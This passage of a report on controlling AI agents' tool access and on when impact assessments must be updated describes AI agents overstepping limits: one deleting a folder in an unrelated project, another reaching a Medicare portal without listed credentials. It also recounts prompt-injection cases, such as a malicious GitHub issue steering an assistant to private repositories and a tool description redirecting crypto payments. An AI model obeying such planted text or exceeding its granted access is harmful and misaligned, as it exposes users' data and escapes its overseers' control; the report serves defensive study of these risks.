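Servers can enforce a tool list more firmly than hosts can. Soormally's company, WunderGraph, assigns scopes to each tool on its server. A client needs one scope to connect, another to see the tools, a third to call any tool, and a fourth for the specific tool. If an update tool requires `employees:write` and the token lacks it, the server refuses the call even if the host has made the tool available to the model.

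### Sandboxes for files and networks

In a sandbox, the operating system limits which files, programs and network addresses a process can use. A sandbox would have kept Anthropic's `git_add` from reaching private keys, whatever path the model supplied. The protocol's security guidance recommends running local servers in one, with minimal access at the start.

The protocol's *Roots* feature lets a client tell a server which directories to work in. According to Model Context Protocol's proposal to retire it, few clients supported Roots and servers did not have to respect it. The July 2026 version deprecates the feature, and Model Context Protocol's list of changes suggests passing directories or files through tool arguments, resource addresses or the server's configuration instead. Roots still works for now and cannot be removed before July 2027, according to the project's register of deprecated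 features (Model Context Protocol, 2026). None of the replacements confines a server either, because the model fills in the directory in a tool argument, and a configuration setting works only if the server's code applies it.

*Securing AI Agent Execution* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) presents AgentBound, a system that limits what MCP servers can reach. Each server comes with a manifest, a short file that lists the general permissions it needs, such as reading files or connecting to the network. When the server starts, the user specifies the details, such as one directory and one web address. AgentBound then runs the server in a container that blocks everything else, without changing the server's code.

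The team tested whether a language model could write the manifests. They generated manifests for 296 of the most popular servers and sent 96 of them to the servers' developers. About three quarters never answered. The rest accepted 17 manifests and rejected four, which gives the reported accuracy of 80.9%. That is a small sample, and the developers who replied may not be representative.

Two of the researchers also wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers. The generated versions agreed on 787 of 816 yes-or-no decisions, or 96.4%. This figure makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because many of the decisions concern permissions such as Bluetooth or the microphone, which hardly any server uses. Most errors were permissions the model left out, which is more likely to stop a server from working than to expose data.

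The attack tests show what a sandbox can and cannot do:

- The team's own malicious server tried to steal a private login key. With the network blocked, it read the key but could not send it. With the file blocked as well, it could not read the key.
- Two servers that secretly switched to an attacker's web address failed to connect.
- A server that tells the time carried instructions in its tool description to redirect cryptocurrency payments made through a different server. AgentBound did not stop this, because every connection involved was a permitted one.
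- A server that passed unfiltered commands to its database remained vulnerable, since it was allowed to use that database.

Bühler and colleagues report that AgentBound stopped all nine attacks in their tests that targeted files, programs or network connections. They wrote or checked by hand the manifests for these tests, and a careless manifest would protect less. AgentBound slowed servers only slightly, adding roughly 0.1 to 0.4 seconds to startup and less than a millisecond on average to each operation.

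A sandbox around the benefit office's case server could permit only a connection to the case database. That would stop the server from copying files to an outside address, but the model could still read a file through the case server and put its contents in a letter, because the letter server has its own sandbox and permitted connection.

### Rules on the flow of information

Controls on individual servers miss risks that arise when servers are used together, so some systems track what has happened in a session and block calls that would complete a dangerous sequence. This is meant to prevent Willison's three conditions for data theft from all occurring in the same session.

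*Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows*, a master's thesis (Ntousakis, 2026), proposes a system called SAMOS. All calls pass through a *gateway*, a program between the host and its servers. Someone gives each tool two labels, each "high" or "low", for the confidentiality of what it reads and of what it writes to. The gateway also keeps a label for the session and updates it after each call.

The thesis applies this to the GitHub attack that Invariant Labs demonstrated. When the assistant lists the issues in the public repository, the gateway marks the session as public. The model then reads the malicious issue and tries to open a private repository, but the gateway blocks the request. The model still follows the malicious instructions, but it never obtains the private data.

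This is one case study of one attack, with no count of how many ordinary tasks the rules would block. They would also block an owner who wants the assistant to use private code to fix a public bug, and the owner would have to start a separate session. SAMOS also assumes that the tools are honest and that people label them correctly. GitHub's file-reading tool is hard to label because it opens both public and private repositories. Its developers would have to split it in two or have it report which kind of repository it had opened.

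Li and colleagues' system, ConLeash, also labels data. If an agent compresses a sensitive file and tries to email the archive, the archive keeps the file's label. Users can also write absolute rules in ordinary language, such as never sending files from outside a project folder. A language model translates each rule into a formal one, and ordinary software enforces it.

In partly synthetic test sessions, ConLeash recognised 341 of the 356 steps that broke such a rule. It missed some because its formal language cannot express certain distinctions. For example, it could not enforce a ban on inviting outsiders to meetings because it had no way to tell an outside email address from an internal one.

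The benefit office could require a caseworker's approval for any letter the assistant sends in a session that has read an uploaded document. A gateway could instead block `send_letter` in those sessions, which would close both of the paths the tool opened, but that would be less workable. Most letters answer something in a case file, so the assistant could hardly ever send one.

### Human approval

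A person asked to approve a call can stop one that no fixed rule covers, because they may know that a claimant has moved house or that a letter makes no sense. But each approval takes attention, and reviewers eventually run out of it.

Li and colleagues use the term *consent erosion* for permissions that widen because people approve requests out of habit. Of the 16 AI agent users they asked, only three read permission prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" simply to make the prompts go away.

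To see what such permissions let through, the team replayed 50 real working sessions from six developers at two companies. The sessions contained 1,435 tool calls, of which 291 went beyond what the user had first approved. In one, an agent working on project A deleted a folder in project B. Permanent approval of a tool or server caught none of the 291, because the user is not prompted again. Claude Code's automatic mode, in which a model checks each call for risk, caught six. ConLeash caught 278.

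The comparison favours ConLeash, because the researchers counted crossings by ConLeash's own definition of a boundary. The automatic mode is instead meant to block actions that are dangerous in any context. The zero is still useful because it shows that permanently approving a tool gives no protection when the tool's arguments change.

ConLeash offers narrower permanent choices, such as reading files only in this folder. In the team's user study, participants chose permanent approval for 46.3% of decisions under ConLeash and 13.3% under ordinary prompts, though the ConLeash approvals were narrower. ConLeash then handled 41.9% of calls without asking. The drawback is that a language model has to interpret each call before the rules apply, which took 4.69 seconds on average. The team expects that preparing and storing the interpretations in advance would remove most of that delay.

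Letting people write their own permission rules in advance might prevent careless clicking. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this in August on 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised an AI assistant through the same simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the assistant's assigned tasks, and seven were *overreach*, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass.

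Participants in one group approved or refused every action. In the second, a model let some actions run and passed the rest to the participant. Participants in the third first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| | Approve every action | Model reviews first | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
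| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreach prompts that people approved | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The people with their own rules blocked the least. After adjustment, their blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points below that of the group that approved everything and 14.5 points below that of the group with the model. Only the 20.1-point difference remained statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

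Participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which left them to decide when an action came up, and they usually approved it. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 on the spot, and "allow" rules let through the other 15. The "never" rules blocked all 31 of the overreach actions they covered. Ten of the 35 participants chose "never" for actions that read private information. Every such action in the simulated day was overreach, so that rule would not have blocked any legitimate actions.

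Yan did not ask participants for their reasons, so the study does not establish why people with their own rules approved more. Perhaps having written rules made them feel protected. The day was scripted, and nobody's own money or data was at risk. Participants may also have liked some of the extra actions. All 31 people in this group who saw a request to phone the airport and confirm the flight agreed to it. Yan added participants to this group after random assignment had ended, but the result was similar without these additions.

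Even the best group let through four in ten overreach actions, so approval should not be the only safeguard against permanent harm. The benefit office can save its caseworkers' attention by settling the clear cases in advance. Policy searches need no approval, and caseworkers should not be able to use a pop-up to approve deleting the case database. That leaves fewer prompts, for actions such as sending letters, where the caseworker has information that the software lacks. Each prompt should show the recipient and the full text, since a tool's name gives the caseworker little to judge.

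### Tool annotations

Tool annotations come last because they block nothing. The protocol has four yes-or-no hints, which a server may attach to each of its tools:

| Hint | What it tells the host | Assumed if missing | What a host might do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | No | Skip the approval prompt if the answer is yes |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may delete or overwrite things | Yes | Show a warning |
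| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call has no further effect | No | Retry after an error if the answer is yes |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside people or content | Yes | Treat the result as untrusted |

A host that follows the cautious defaults treats an unlabelled tool as one that may destroy data, may bring in hostile text and cannot safely repeat a call. However, many servers supply no labels, and hosts differ in how strictly they apply the defaults.

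The Model Context Protocol maintainers explain in their post why annotations cannot enforce anything. An annotation may be false, and even a true one doesn't help the model resist instructions hidden in a document. An annotation on one tool also cannot describe the danger of combining that tool with others. Anyone who needs a guarantee that a tool cannot send data out should use network controls or a sandbox. When the project first discussed annotations, Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a client could use a flag that it cannot trust.

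The office can trust some servers. If its own staff wrote the letter server, labeling a tool "destructive" is a quick way to make the host ask for approval before running it. Labels can also feed an automatic rule that combines them with other evidence, such as one that blocks open-world tools once a session has read private data. The maintainers add that labels work best when they remain useful even if some servers get them wrong.

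If the office doesn't trust a server, it can let the server's labels add precautions but never remove them, because a false "read-only" label could lead to the loss of a case file, while a false warning only causes an unnecessary prompt. Labels written in good faith may also need correcting. The supplier of the case server might reasonably mark `read_case` as closed to the outside world, because it contacts only the council's database. But the office knows that applicants upload some of the database's contents, so it should mark the tool as open.

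Yan built a language-model labeller, which could save an office from labelling hundreds of tools by hand, but concludes that it is not reliable enough to serve as a security boundary on its own. Yan tested it on 120 tools, using their names, descriptions and inputs. With a "never" rule in force for each kind of action, it failed to stop 14% of the tools that the rule should have covered and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Sending its uncertain cases to a person reduced the misses only to 11%, because the model had been confident about most of its mistakes. The test included no tools with deliberately misleading descriptions.

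## When laws and standards require an impact assessment to be updated

If the benefit office gives its assistant a tool for sending letters, or opens the case account to more districts, a law or standard may require it to revise its impact assessment. This depends on the country, on who built the assistant, and on how the rule describes a change. The binding provisions in the table refer to changes in risk, purpose, scope or the system as a whole, and none mentions credentials or the set of tools that a model can call. Someone therefore has to judge whether a new permission amounts to one of those changes.

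| Provision | Who has to follow it | What prompts an update or review | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 27 | Public bodies and some private organisations that use high-risk AI | The organisation considers part of its assessment out of date | Law, but applies only from 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, "substantial modification" | Providers of high-risk AI | An unplanned change that affects compliance or the intended purpose | As above for the uses listed in Annex III |
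| GDPR, Article 35(11) | Organisations that decide why and how to process personal data | A change in the risk | Has applied since May 2018 |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Federal agencies | A schedule and procedure that the agency sets | Issued in April 2025, with a year to comply |
| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Federal departments | A schedule, and any change in functionality or scope | Took effect in April 2019 |
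| Colorado's law on automated decisions | Businesses that use automated tools for important decisions about consumers | Nothing, because it requires no impact assessment | Due to start on 1 January 2027 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 and 42005 | Organisations that choose to, or whose contracts require it | Planned intervals and significant changes | Published in 2023 and 2025 |
| NIST SP 800-53, control CM-4 | US federal agencies; voluntary for others | Every change to the system | Current wording dates from 2020 |

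### The EU's fundamental rights impact assessment

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, sets its most demanding rules for high-risk systems. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, lists some systems that give people access to essential public services as high-risk. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, covers systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce or withdraw them.

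An assistant that assesses housing-benefit claims would probably be high-risk, but one that only finds documents might not be. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) explains that a provider may classify a system as not high-risk if the system only does preparatory work for someone else's assessment and poses no significant risk of harm. Under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, as summarised in Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, human involvement, such as a caseworker checking the result, has no effect on the classification because it doesn't change what the system is for.

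A new tool can therefore bring an office under these rules for the first time. If the assistant has only summarised documents and then gains a tool that suspends payments, it can do more than prepare a caseworker's decision.

The European Commission's *Article 27* gives the wording of the assessment duty. It binds public bodies and private organisations that provide public services, except when the high-risk system is for critical infrastructure. It also binds organisations that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Before first using the system, they must describe six things, and new access could affect most of them:

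| What the assessment must describe | If the assistant gains `send_letter` | If the case account opens to more districts |
|---|---|---|
| The process in which the office uses the system | Letters go out without a caseworker's review | Staff in other districts may use it too |
| How long and how often the office will use it | Perhaps no change | Probably more often |
| The categories of people it may affect | Still claimants | Claimants elsewhere, perhaps with different needs |
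| The specific risks of harm to them | One household's details could go to another | A leak could expose more households |
| Human oversight | The check before sending has gone | Reviewers may not know the other districts' cases |
| What the office will do if harm occurs, including complaints | It needs a way to correct letters already sent | Each district's claimants need someone to complain to |

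Paragraph 2 requires the deployer (the organisation using the system) to "take the necessary steps to update the information" if it "considers that any of the elements" has changed or is out of date. The paragraph sets no deadline and no minimum size of change. Because the duty is to update information, an office could revise two of the six entries and leave the others alone.

The verb "considers" makes the duty to update depend on the deployer's own opinion. An office that never compares its assessment with the assistant's current access may never conclude that anything has changed. The paragraph doesn't require anyone to make that comparison, though a regulator might well regard failing to make it as a breach. The office must also send the results of its assessment to the national market surveillance authority, but the article doesn't make clear whether it must send later updates.

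### Dates after the 2026 amendment

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, postponed the duties on high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The lawmakers said they did this mainly because technical standards and national authorities were late. They did not change the paragraph on updating.

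The Act will apply to a high-risk system that was on the market or in service before those dates only if its design changes significantly afterwards. For systems meant for public authorities, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed significantly. If the benefit office's assistant is high-risk and went into service in 2026, the full duties would begin with its first significant design change after 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2030, whichever comes first.

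A new tool could count as a significant design change under the amendment. The amendment doesn't define "significant", but its explanatory text confirms that the provider must comply fully after such a change. A database account with broader access is harder to classify, because an administrator can change what the assistant can reach without altering its design.

### When a change counts as a substantial modification

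The Act has a second test for changes, which concerns the provider: the organisation that develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it into service under its own name. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a *substantial modification* as a change that meets three conditions:

1. It happens after the system has gone on the market or into service.
2. It was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment".
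3. It affects the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk AI, or it modifies the intended purpose that the provider assessed.

In a *conformity assessment*, the provider demonstrates that a system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, data, accuracy, cybersecurity and human oversight. It is separate from the deployer's impact assessment. After a substantial modification, the system counts as new under the Act, and the provider needs a new conformity assessment. Arguably, a deployer would then be using a new system for the first time and would also need a new impact assessment, but Article 27 does not say this explicitly.

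The European Commission's *Recital 128*, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, refers to a change that "may affect" compliance, which is a lower threshold than the definition's "is affected". The difference matters less in practice, because a provider can't know whether an unplanned tool affects compliance without checking.

Schnurr's paper for CERRE, a research centre whose members include Apple and Microsoft, gives the example of a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer later uses it to choose existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance and performance records, and adds a feature that analyses video. Together, these changes are likely to be a substantial modification if they were not foreseen in the original assessment, because they move the system to a different listed use and give it new data and functions.

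In a variant of the example, the retailer keeps the same data and functions but uses the system for every job it advertises. Many more people are affected, yet Schnurr finds the answer unclear, because the expanded purpose still falls within the same listed use. An assistant that goes from handling one district's claims to handling six districts' is in much the same position.

The term "substantial modification" comes from EU product-safety law. Schnurr condenses the advice in the Commission's 2022 guide to that law into a rule of thumb that a change is substantial if it goes beyond what the first risk assessment covered, creates a new danger or worsens an existing one, and requires extra protection. Under the guide, a manufacturer need not repeat tests on parts that the change doesn't affect.

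Under this approach, the scope of the first conformity assessment affects which later changes count as substantial modifications. A provider that starts with one district but plans and tests for six can add the other five later without a substantial modification. Schnurr calls this a strategic choice for providers. A broad assessment is only worth having if the provider examined what it covers, and a provider can't have examined what "any future tools" would do.

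Article 96 of the EU AI Act obliges the European Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification, which were still in preparation in June 2026. Schnurr suggests that the guidelines sort changes by whether they occur in the model, the surrounding system, the safeguards or the organisation. Schnurr's examples of changes to the surrounding system include adding external tools and connecting further data sources, which are closer to an MCP installation than anything in the Act's definition of substantial modification. Schnurr says these changes may alter a system's risks, but doesn't propose that each one should automatically count as substantial.

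The paper also cites draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products with a very similar definition. The draft's criteria are whether a software update opens new ways to attack, makes new attack scenarios possible, or changes the likelihood or effect of known risks. At the benefit office, `send_letter` would meet the second criterion because it creates two paths for stealing data through the assistant, where there were none before. The draft covers only cybersecurity, so it would not help to judge the harm from a letter that wrongly demands a document.

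All these tests compare one system with its own earlier state, so they can miss changes that arise from interactions between systems. Schnurr gives the example of a hospital where one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses that score to set its alarm thresholds on the ward. The first supplier recalibrates its score under a plan that its conformity assessment already covers, so the update is probably not a substantial modification. The ward system may then give worse warnings even though nobody has changed it. MCP servers from different suppliers can affect one another in the same way, through the model.

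### Who has to act when the user changes the system

An organisation that only meant to use an AI system can become its provider. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) lists several ways, including substantially modifying a high-risk system, using a general-purpose tool for a high-risk purpose, and creating an agent for such a purpose. If the benefit office built its assistant from a general-purpose model and connected the tools itself, it could well have the duties of both provider and deployer.

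It is often hard to tell when a general-purpose assistant has acquired a high-risk purpose. Schnurr describes a company that licenses one for all its staff, and some of them use it in the personnel department to summarise CVs and compare candidates. Such an assistant has no initial conformity assessment, so there is no baseline for measuring a change. A low threshold for deciding that the purpose has changed turns many ordinary users into providers, while with a high threshold the same work falls outside the rules because nobody bought a product labelled for recruitment.

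The 2026 amendment adds detail to the original provider's duties towards an organisation that takes over its role. The provider must supply enough technical documentation, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and give access for testing. These duties do not apply if the provider clearly specified that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one. An office should therefore read the licence before adding a tool that suspends payments, because it may then have to produce the documentation without the provider's help.

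Article 25(4) is the only provision here that refers to suppliers of tools. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and a company that supplies tools or components for it to agree in writing what information and technical access the supplier will give. The amendment makes breaches of this duty subject to fines. The duty does not apply to tools that a supplier makes publicly available under a free and open-source licence, which will include many MCP servers. The office can usually read such a server's code, but the Act gives it no right to be told when the code changes.

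### The data protection impact assessment

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to a benefit office in the EU, whereas the AI Act's high-risk duties do not yet apply. It requires an organisation to carry out a data protection impact assessment before processing personal data in a way that is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. The assessment must describe the processing, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and the measures against them. The UK's version of the GDPR contains the same requirement.

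Article 35(11) requires the organisation to carry out a review, "where necessary", "to assess if processing is performed in accordance with the data protection impact assessment", and to do so "at least when there is a change of the risk". Read literally, this requires the organisation to compare its practice with the document. If the document describes an account limited to the North district and the account now gives access to six districts, the office has to change either the account's access or the document.

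European data protection authorities interpreted the duty broadly in their 2017 guidelines on these assessments. They regard the assessment as a continual process and note that risk can change with the data, the hardware and software used for the processing, or the threats. A new namespace of claimants' files clearly changes the risk. A tool such as `search_policy`, which returns only documents written by staff, probably doesn't, unless it gives the assistant a way to send claimants' data elsewhere.

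The duty applies to processing of personal data, but it covers harms other than loss of privacy. A tenant who loses a payment because the assistant misread a case file has been harmed by that processing, so the assessment should include the risk.

The AI Act's amendment lets a deployer insert cross-references to its data protection assessment, or relevant parts of it, into its fundamental rights assessment. This saves writing the same description twice. But an outdated entry in the data protection assessment then makes the fundamental rights assessment wrong too, so the office needs a note of which passages the two share.

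### Government rules in the United States and Canada

Memorandum M-25-21 from the White House Office of Management and Budget requires US federal agencies to complete an impact assessment before they deploy "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. The assessment must include a schedule and procedure for reassessment. The agency must also monitor the system for changes after deployment.

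In effect, each agency decides what triggers an update. If its procedure lists new tools and broader credentials, either change will prompt one. An agency that requires only a yearly update could add a payment tool in February and not assess it until the following January. The White House can replace such a memorandum without going through Congress. This one replaced its predecessor after about a year, so agencies should check for a later version before relying on it.

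Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds federal departments that use automated systems to make or support administrative decisions. Before a system goes live, the department must complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places the system on one of four impact levels, and publish the result. It must review and update the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functionality or scope changes.

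The directive would clearly cover adding a letter-sending tool, which changes functionality, and adding five more districts, which changes scope. Its wording is less clear about permissions that no tool uses yet. If an administrator gives the case account the right to delete records while `read_case` still only reads them, the system's effective authority grows, but it does the same work for the same people. A department could argue that neither its functionality nor its scope has changed.

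Colorado's 2024 AI Act, once the main American example of a state law with a duty to reassess, would have required organisations using high-risk systems to repeat their impact assessments every year and within 90 days of an intentional and substantial modification. The duty never took effect. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* describes how the state delayed the start from February to 30 June 2026. The governor then signed a law on 14 May that replaced the original framework entirely.

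Colorado's new law does not require impact assessments. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) describes requirements for transparency, documentation and consumer rights where an automated tool materially influences a consequential decision. According to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), the state also dropped the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. A new tool could still trigger the law's requirements if it lets an AI system materially influence consequential decisions it previously had no part in.

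The 1 January 2027 start date of Colorado's replacement AI law is uncertain. Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) describes the date as conditional on the attorney general finishing the necessary rules in time, and Davis Wright Tremaine warns that a pending legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay it. Compliance checklists that still list Colorado's 90-day rule are out of date.

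### Voluntary standards and the analysis of changes

ISO/IEC 42001 is a voluntary international standard for managing AI within an organisation. Customers may require it in contracts, and an organisation must meet its requirements to be certified. Clause 8.4 requires impact assessments "at planned intervals or when significant changes are proposed to occur". Because the clause covers proposed changes, the organisation has to do the assessment while it can still decide against the change. The European duties to update or review an assessment, by contrast, take effect when something has changed.

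The organisation decides what is significant. An auditor can ask the benefit office for its criteria and records of past decisions, so the office has a reason to write down whether a new tool or namespace counts as significant. ISO/IEC 42005 is a companion guide to carrying out the assessments. Clause 5.4, on timing, treats an impact assessment as something to revisit during a system's life. Organisations cannot be certified against the guide because it contains only recommendations.

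The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes SP 800-53, a catalogue of security and privacy controls. Federal agencies have to use it, and many other organisations choose to. Control CM-4 requires an organisation to analyse changes to a system for "potential security and privacy impacts prior to change implementation". It applies even to small changes, because nobody can tell whether a change is harmless before looking at it. A related enhancement calls for the organisation to verify after the change that the affected controls still work. The benefit office could do this by requesting a case in a district that should still be off limits and checking that the request is refused.

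CM-4 covers less than an impact assessment does. Its analysts would examine whether `send_letter` could leak data, but the control doesn't require them to consider a claimant who panics at a mistaken demand for documents. It also doesn't require anyone to revise an impact assessment afterwards. The analysis produces information that the person responsible for the assessment needs, but someone has to pass it on to them.

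### What guidance on AI agents adds

Guidance written for AI agents covers tool access more directly than the laws do. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework's first step is to assess and limit an agent's risks before deployment. The risk factors include which data and external systems the agent can reach and whether its actions are reversible. Adding a tool or widening a namespace changes those factors, so an office following the framework would have good reason to repeat that step. The framework is advisory, as is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which government agencies from several countries issued jointly in 2026, and neither creates a legal duty to update an assessment.

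The European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk AI address agents that work together. According to Mondaq, AI systems that jointly have a material influence on a decision about a person count as a single system for classification. This prevents a provider from splitting a high-risk system into parts that each look harmless. The benefit office, for example, couldn't avoid the high-risk rules by having one agent summarise a claim, a second score it and a third suspend the payment. The guidelines, which were open for comment until 23 June, cover how to classify a system and don't specify when a later change requires an updated impact assessment.

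Schnurr raises a further problem that the guidelines may not solve. The Act ties high-risk status to a purpose that somebody chose, but an agent with broad access to an organisation's systems may start doing high-risk work that nobody assigned to it. For example, a general office assistant asked to clear a backlog of claims might begin ranking them by how likely they are to be fraudulent, without anyone having decided to change its purpose. Schnurr thinks further guidance may be needed on who would then be responsible. In the meantime, an organisation can limit the unassigned work a general-purpose agent could take on by limiting the namespaces it can reach.

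### One credential widened from one district to six

Suppose an administrator widens the case account's access from the North district to all six. The tools, model and instructions stay the same. For this comparison, assume that the assistant is high-risk, the AI Act's duties already apply, and the office has adopted CM-4.

Article 27 requires the office to update any of the six descriptions that it considers outdated. Whether a description is outdated depends largely on how the office worded it. If the entry on affected people reads "housing-benefit claimants in the North district", it is now wrong, but if it reads only "housing-benefit claimants", the office could argue that the category is the same, because the article requires categories of people and not their number. Leaving the entry on risks unchanged is harder to justify, because a single injected instruction could previously expose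 up to 4,000 case files and can now expose those of six districts.

The definition of substantial modification leaves more to judgement. The change happened after the assistant went into service, and if the conformity assessment covered only North, the change was not foreseen. It is then a substantial modification if it affects compliance or changes the intended purpose. The Act's definition of intended purpose includes the "specific context and conditions of use" in the provider's documents, so a manual that names one district supports the view that the purpose has changed, while one that describes help with housing-benefit claims without naming a district supports the view that it has not. Compliance could also suffer if, for example, another district's applicants often write in a language on which nobody tested the assistant.

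CM-4 requires the office to analyse the change before the administrator makes it, whether or not it is significant. The analysts would find that a leak could affect more households after the change, and they could recommend a separate account for each district.

Under CM-4, the office has to judge where the system ends. If it counts the database account as part of the assistant, the administrator needs an analysis before widening its access. If the council's database team manages the account as part of a different system, the team may analyse the change for the database, find no problem, and never tell the people responsible for the assistant.

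## Which changes should prompt a reassessment

An organisation should reassess its AI system when a change takes the system outside its *assessed limits* or removes a safeguard that the current impact assessment relies on. Such a change is a *trigger*. The assessed limits are the tools, permissions, namespaces, identities and approvals that the assessment covers.

No law contains the rule in this form, but several provisions support its core by requiring an update when a system's risks, functions or scope change. Guidance is more specific. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* advises federal departments to reassess an agent's risks and controls if its tools, data sources, permissions or scope change. The part of the rule about safeguards, several of the triggers below, and the sorting of changes by how much review they need are based on argument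 rather than law or guidance.

Safety engineers do something similar when they write a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends that a safety case for an AI system in use define the events that require reassessment, such as a change in deployment scope, and the conditions under which the argument no longer holds. It also warns that without a definition of the system, nobody can tell what the safety case covers. An impact assessment that describes the system only as "an assistant for caseworkers" has the same weakness.

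### Writing the limits down

The limits are not the same as the inventory. The inventory records what the assistant can reach today, and the limits record what the assessors considered and accepted. For the benefit office's original assistant, a shortened version might read:

```yaml
system: housing-benefit-assistant
tools: [search_cases, read_case, search_policy, draft_letter]
case_account:
  permissions: [read]
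  namespace: North district case files
  maximum_files: 4500
letter_account:
  permissions: [create drafts]
untrusted_content: [documents uploaded by applicants]
outward_channels: []
safeguards:
  - a caseworker reads every letter before sending it
  - only staff can add documents to the policy library
```

North has 4,000 case files, so the maximum of 4,500 leaves room for ordinary growth. The safeguards are easy to forget because they describe what people do, and no server or database lists them.

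Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *AgentRiskBOM*, propose a longer file of this kind, modelled on the lists of components that software makers publish. It has fields for an agent's tools, credentials, memory, approvals and logs. They use the term *authority drift* for a change in what an agent can do or is permitted to do, even if its model and code stay the same. To test the format, they used it to describe 13 open-source agents, then made 33 changes to the descriptions, such as adding a tool or removing an approval. Their comparison program identified the type of all 33 changes.

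That result shows that software can easily compare two written versions once the limits have fixed fields, but not that the files match the access actually granted. If an administrator widens the case account's permissions and nobody edits the file, the two versions will be identical.

The same study gives a reason to name specific changes as triggers instead of waiting for a risk score to rise. Dutta and Moharir scored the agents with two formulas, which ranked them in a similar order (a correlation of 0.73) but gave the same label, such as "Moderate" or "High", only 46% of the time. If the office reassessed its assistant only when it moved up a label, the choice of formula could determine whether the office did a review.

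### The list of triggers

| Trigger | Example at the benefit office | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to read becomes permission to write, delete, send or run | The case account gains the right to change records | Guidance, and law if the system's functions change |
| A shared service account replaces the user's own identity | `read_case` stops using each caseworker's login | Argument |
| Someone removes an approval or another safeguard | Letters go out without a caseworker's check | Argument |
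| The system gains a namespace, tenant or group of people | The case account opens to another district | Guidance, and law if the risk or scope changes |
| The system moves from test to production | The assistant starts working on real cases | Argument |
| The system gains internet access | A firewall rule lets the policy server fetch web pages | Argument |
| The model starts reading a new source of untrusted content | Landlords can add documents to the policy library | Guidance |
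| Someone connects a new server beside the existing ones | The host gains a shared inbox | Guidance |
| A connected system starts acting on the assistant's output | A program posts saved drafts automatically | Argument |

### Why changes to permissions matter

The right to write, delete or send should trigger a reassessment as soon as an account has it, even if no tool uses it yet, because a bug or a later tool could. Permission to run programs can be the broadest permission, because a program can do whatever the account and the machine allow. The Canadian guide recommends read-only access by default, with the ability to edit or act added only for the step that needs it. This also makes the trigger easier to apply, because each addition is a separate decision.

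Replacing a user's identity with a service account can widen access even when no tool changes. Suppose `read_case` had used each caseworker's own login, and each of 20 caseworkers could open 200 files. After a switch to one account that can open all 4,000 files, any caseworker could ask the assistant for any file, and an instruction hidden in a document could reach all of them too. The database's log would show one account name instead of 20. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly with agencies from four other countries, warns of a related danger, that attackers can steal keys that several agents share and then carry out sensitive operations under a trusted identity.

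Removing an approval matters because the assessors may have rated a harm as unlikely only on the assumption that a person would catch it. An approval can be removed by a settings change, a caseworker's click on "always allow", or a reorganisation that leaves nobody to read the drafts. But the Canadian guide accepts that a confirmation step may be unnecessary where the expected impact is demonstrably low and the action is trivial to reverse. On that reasoning, the office could stop asking for confirmation before `draft_letter` saves a draft and just log the change.

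The same trigger applies to technical safeguards, such as a sandbox, a gateway rule or a backup that the assistant's account cannot delete. It also applies to replacing the model if the assessors relied on the old model's resistance to injected instructions.

### Why changes to reach matter

A new namespace usually increases the number of people the system affects, and they may differ from those the assessors considered. Opening another district's files means a leak could expose more people's information. It may also bring in claimants who read the office's letters in translation, and a badly worded draft could cause them more serious problems. A new tenant, such as a neighbouring council on the same service, adds a second organisation with its own duties to the people in its files.

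When an assistant moves from test to production, its mistakes start to affect real claimants. Settings that were harmless with invented cases can carry over, such as a broad test credential or permission to run every tool call without asking.

Internet access can expose the system to hostile text and let it send private data out, so one firewall rule may create two of the three conditions for data theft. It can also let the system reach services for which it has no listed credentials, as happened when the OpenAI agent got into the Medicare portal.

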